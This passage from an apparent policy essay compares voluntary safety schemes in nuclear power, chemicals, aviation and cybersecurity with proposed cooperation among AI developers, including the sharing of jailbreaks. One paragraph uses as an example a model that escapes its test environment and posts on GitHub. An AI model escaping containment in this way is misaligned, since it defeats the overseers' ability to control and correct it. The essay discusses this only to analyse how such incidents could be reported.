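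One possible reason is that the auditors certified management practices, and a company can document a leak well without fixing it. Another, which Li and colleagues suggest in their 2014 draft, is that all plants, members or not, already had their own reasons to prevent accidents. In either case, hiring an auditor is not enough. The White House Accord is closer to this version of Responsible Care than to INPO, because its signatories choose their own auditors and the text names no penalty for a bad report.

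### Why airlines report their mistakes

Two crashes in 1996, of ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800, killed 340 people. A White House commission then told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. In 1997 the industry and the government set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet that target. Its members include Boeing, Airbus, airline associations, pilots' unions and the FAA. According to FAA slides, CAST relies on voluntary commitments and makes decisions by consensus.

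CAST uses data to find the causes of accidents and develops measures against them, which airlines adopt voluntarily. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. MITRE, a non-profit that analyses safety data for the industry, credits CAST with the whole reduction. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* is more careful and also mentions new aircraft, regulations and other activities. As with INPO, there was no group of similar airlines outside the programme for comparison.

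CAST is voluntary in a different sense than the White House Accord. The FAA expects every airline to assess the risks that CAST identifies and to act on them, and its inspectors follow up. An airline may choose a different solution, but it answers to an agency that can ground its aircraft.

As crashes became rare, the industry needed to learn from events that had nearly caused them. In 2007 the industry and the FAA launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the Flight Safety Foundation calls a logical spinoff of CAST. ASIAS combines FAA records with the airlines' own confidential data to find new hazards and check whether earlier measures worked.

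An airline has reasons to keep a near miss to itself, but several protections weaken those reasons. MITRE analyses the data, so competitors don't have to share it directly with each other. ASIAS removes identifying details and pools the results. NBAA, the business aviation association, tells members they can compare their safety with the rest of the industry's, which gives even a selfish operator a reason to take part. Federal rules also bar the FAA from using data from approved flight-monitoring programmes to punish an airline, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA (2016) explained that it takes this approach because operators who fear punishment will hide honest mistakes.

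OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited airlines as a precedent for OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The comparison is fair in some ways. Airlines compete for passengers but still help each other avoid crashes. OpenAI's missed warning of May 2026 was also the kind of honest mistake that a company should be able to report without being punished.

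But the airlines' regulator took part, whereas the standards body that the three AI developers are planning would have no government oversight. Anonymity is also much harder to preserve among so few companies. If the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had received an anonymous report of a model that escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, they could probably have guessed whose it was. A body like MITRE could help by passing on the technical flaw without the details of the incident. That would work well for a jailbreak that affects several models, but badly for a dangerous ability that only the leading model has.

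Success is also easier to measure in aviation. Everyone agrees on what a fatal crash is, and there were enough of them in the 1990s to show which safety measures were most urgent. AI developers want to prevent disasters that have not happened yet, so they could run an excellent programme for ten years and have no comparable figure to show that it worked.

### Sharing news of cyberattacks

The FMF's exchange of jailbreaks most resembles an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), in which organisations tell each other about attacks on their computer systems. A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged industries to set up such centres. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) records that 19 leading technology companies announced one for their industry, IT-ISAC, in January 2001. IT-ISAC acknowledges in *The Value of an Industry Information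 Sharing Forum* that for the model to succeed, "traditional competitors must become collaborators".

Members can free ride by reading everyone else's warnings and sending none, as game theorists have predicted. Researchers and international organisations have warned for years that people hold back even where the technical means of sharing exist. Legal protection doesn't seem to solve the problem, since the 2015 US law that exempts cyber-threat sharing from antitrust claims appears to have done little to increase sharing. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that people remain reluctant to share even when rules require it, and sometimes find ways around those rules.

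Mermoud and colleagues surveyed the Swiss national centre, whose 424 members were senior security managers from banks, energy companies, hospitals, government and other organisations. Each had passed a background check. They could choose how much to share and with whom. Typically one member posted a short notice about a threat on an internal message board, another replied, and the two met in person, perhaps over lunch, to exchange the details. Members therefore put the least sensitive information in writing and shared the rest in person with people they had chosen.

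In all, 262 members answered questions about how often they shared information and how often they responded to other people's notices:

| What the member believed | Shared more often? | Responded more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Others will help me in return | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | No, less often | No, less often |
| My colleagues' knowledge is reliable and useful | Yes | No clear link |
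| Sharing will bring me a raise, a bonus or job security | Yes | No clear link |
| Sharing improves my reputation | No clear link | No clear link |

These are correlations in self-reported data, so people who share a lot may expect help because they have received it. Still, both kinds of sharing were linked to reciprocity and effort, which a sharing agreement can influence. A standard form for warnings and a shared log of them would help with both.

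The result on trust covers only trust in colleagues' knowledge, not in their honesty. Mermoud and co-authors had included a statement that colleagues wouldn't take advantage of what they learned, but dropped it because the answers didn't fit statistically with the others. Trust in colleagues' knowledge also did not replace reciprocity. When members rated that knowledge highly, their sharing depended less on the prospect of a bonus, but its link to expecting help in return was no weaker.

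Personal acquaintance probably also matters, though the Swiss survey can't show how much, because all the members it covered met face to face. Eleven organisations with experience of sharing information all told researchers in 2001 that trust was essential, and that people could build it only over time and mainly through personal relationships. But Mermoud and colleagues found no link between sharing and length of membership, so time alone may not be enough.

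An information-sharing centre can do little to a member that stays silent, but other members can stop inviting its representative to lunch. The arrangement is almost purely a relational contract. It may work better in Switzerland than it would between OpenAI and Anthropic, because those two compete, while a bank loses nothing to a hospital by describing how criminals broke into its network.

### How AI developers compare

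| | What members agree to | Who checks | What a breach costs | What researchers or officials measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear institute | Inspections, and plans to fix problems | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible action by the regulator | Large safety gains, with no comparison group |
| Responsible Care | Six codes of practice | The company itself; outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, in theory | No benefit for emissions; mixed results for accidents |
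| Aviation programmes | Safety measures and shared data | FAA inspectors; MITRE analyses the data | Trouble with the FAA | Fatality risk down 83% in ten years, partly for other reasons |
| Swiss cybersecurity centre | Optional sharing in a closed group | Members judge each other | Fewer favours in return | Who shares and why, not how many attacks it prevents |

In nuclear power and aviation, an accident at one company harmed the others. AI developers face a similar risk, at least politically. Regulators investigated Anthropic as well as OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. But an AI developer can also profit from a rival's accident, because a worried business can move its work from ChatGPT to Claude within days. A household near Three Mile Island had to keep buying electricity from the same utility.

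A shared reputation was not enough for the chemical companies. King and Lenox suggest this was because a trade association can protect its members' reputation by working on public opinion instead of on pollution. AI developers have the same option. The oil spill commission was worried enough about this risk to insist that any safety body for offshore drilling be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry.

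INPO and the FAA could also send inspectors who knew the technology well. AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the expertise, but they work on a much smaller scale. INPO had about 400 employees and a $99 million budget in 2010, while METR's team at Anthropic has six people. INPO also borrowed many of its inspectors from other utilities, which gave every plant a chance to learn from the rest. AI developers could hardly do the same, since it would mean, for example, Anthropic letting OpenAI's engineers spend two weeks examining how it trains its models.

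Oil companies had the same difficulty. Michael Bromwich, who headed the agency that regulated offshore drilling, warned the commission that inspections might reveal technical secrets that companies didn't want to share. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, added that the industry kept moving to new places and using new technologies, while nuclear plants stayed in place and used a few known designs. Frontier AI resembles oil drilling more than nuclear power in both respects. The commission still thought a safety institute was possible if it protected confidential information. For AI developers, that means relying on independent evaluators rather than each other's staff.

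INPO and Responsible Care differ most clearly in their penalties. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, describe the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000, INPO had needed to report its own findings on a plant to the NRC only twice, and one of those reports led to a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King likewise notes that effective programmes discipline their members through outside groups or the threat of government regulation.

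A trade association can't easily impose such a penalty, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other. Voluntary oversight without such a penalty has also failed badly. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

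No federal agency can yet shut down a frontier developer's training as the NRC could shut down Peach Bottom. California's fines are small for companies of this size, and no insurer is known to require developers to belong to a safety body. If Congress gave a regulator the power to stop dangerous training, as Amodei has proposed, evaluators could report to it when a developer ignored their findings. Mandatory insurance might have some of the same effect, though insurers would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

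Finally, the companies that cooperated successfully seldom competed over what they shared. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them had regional monopolies, so a utility didn't lose customers by telling the others about a faulty valve. Airlines compete on fares and routes but gain little from knowing something about wind shear that others don't. Parts of the US have since opened electricity generation to competition, and INPO has survived. That is mildly encouraging, but INPO had years to establish itself first, whereas AI developers would be setting up their institution while already competing hard with each other.

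How much this matters depends on what the developers share. Reporting a jailbreak is like reporting the faulty valve, but reporting a dangerous capability also reveals to rivals how far a developer's research has got.
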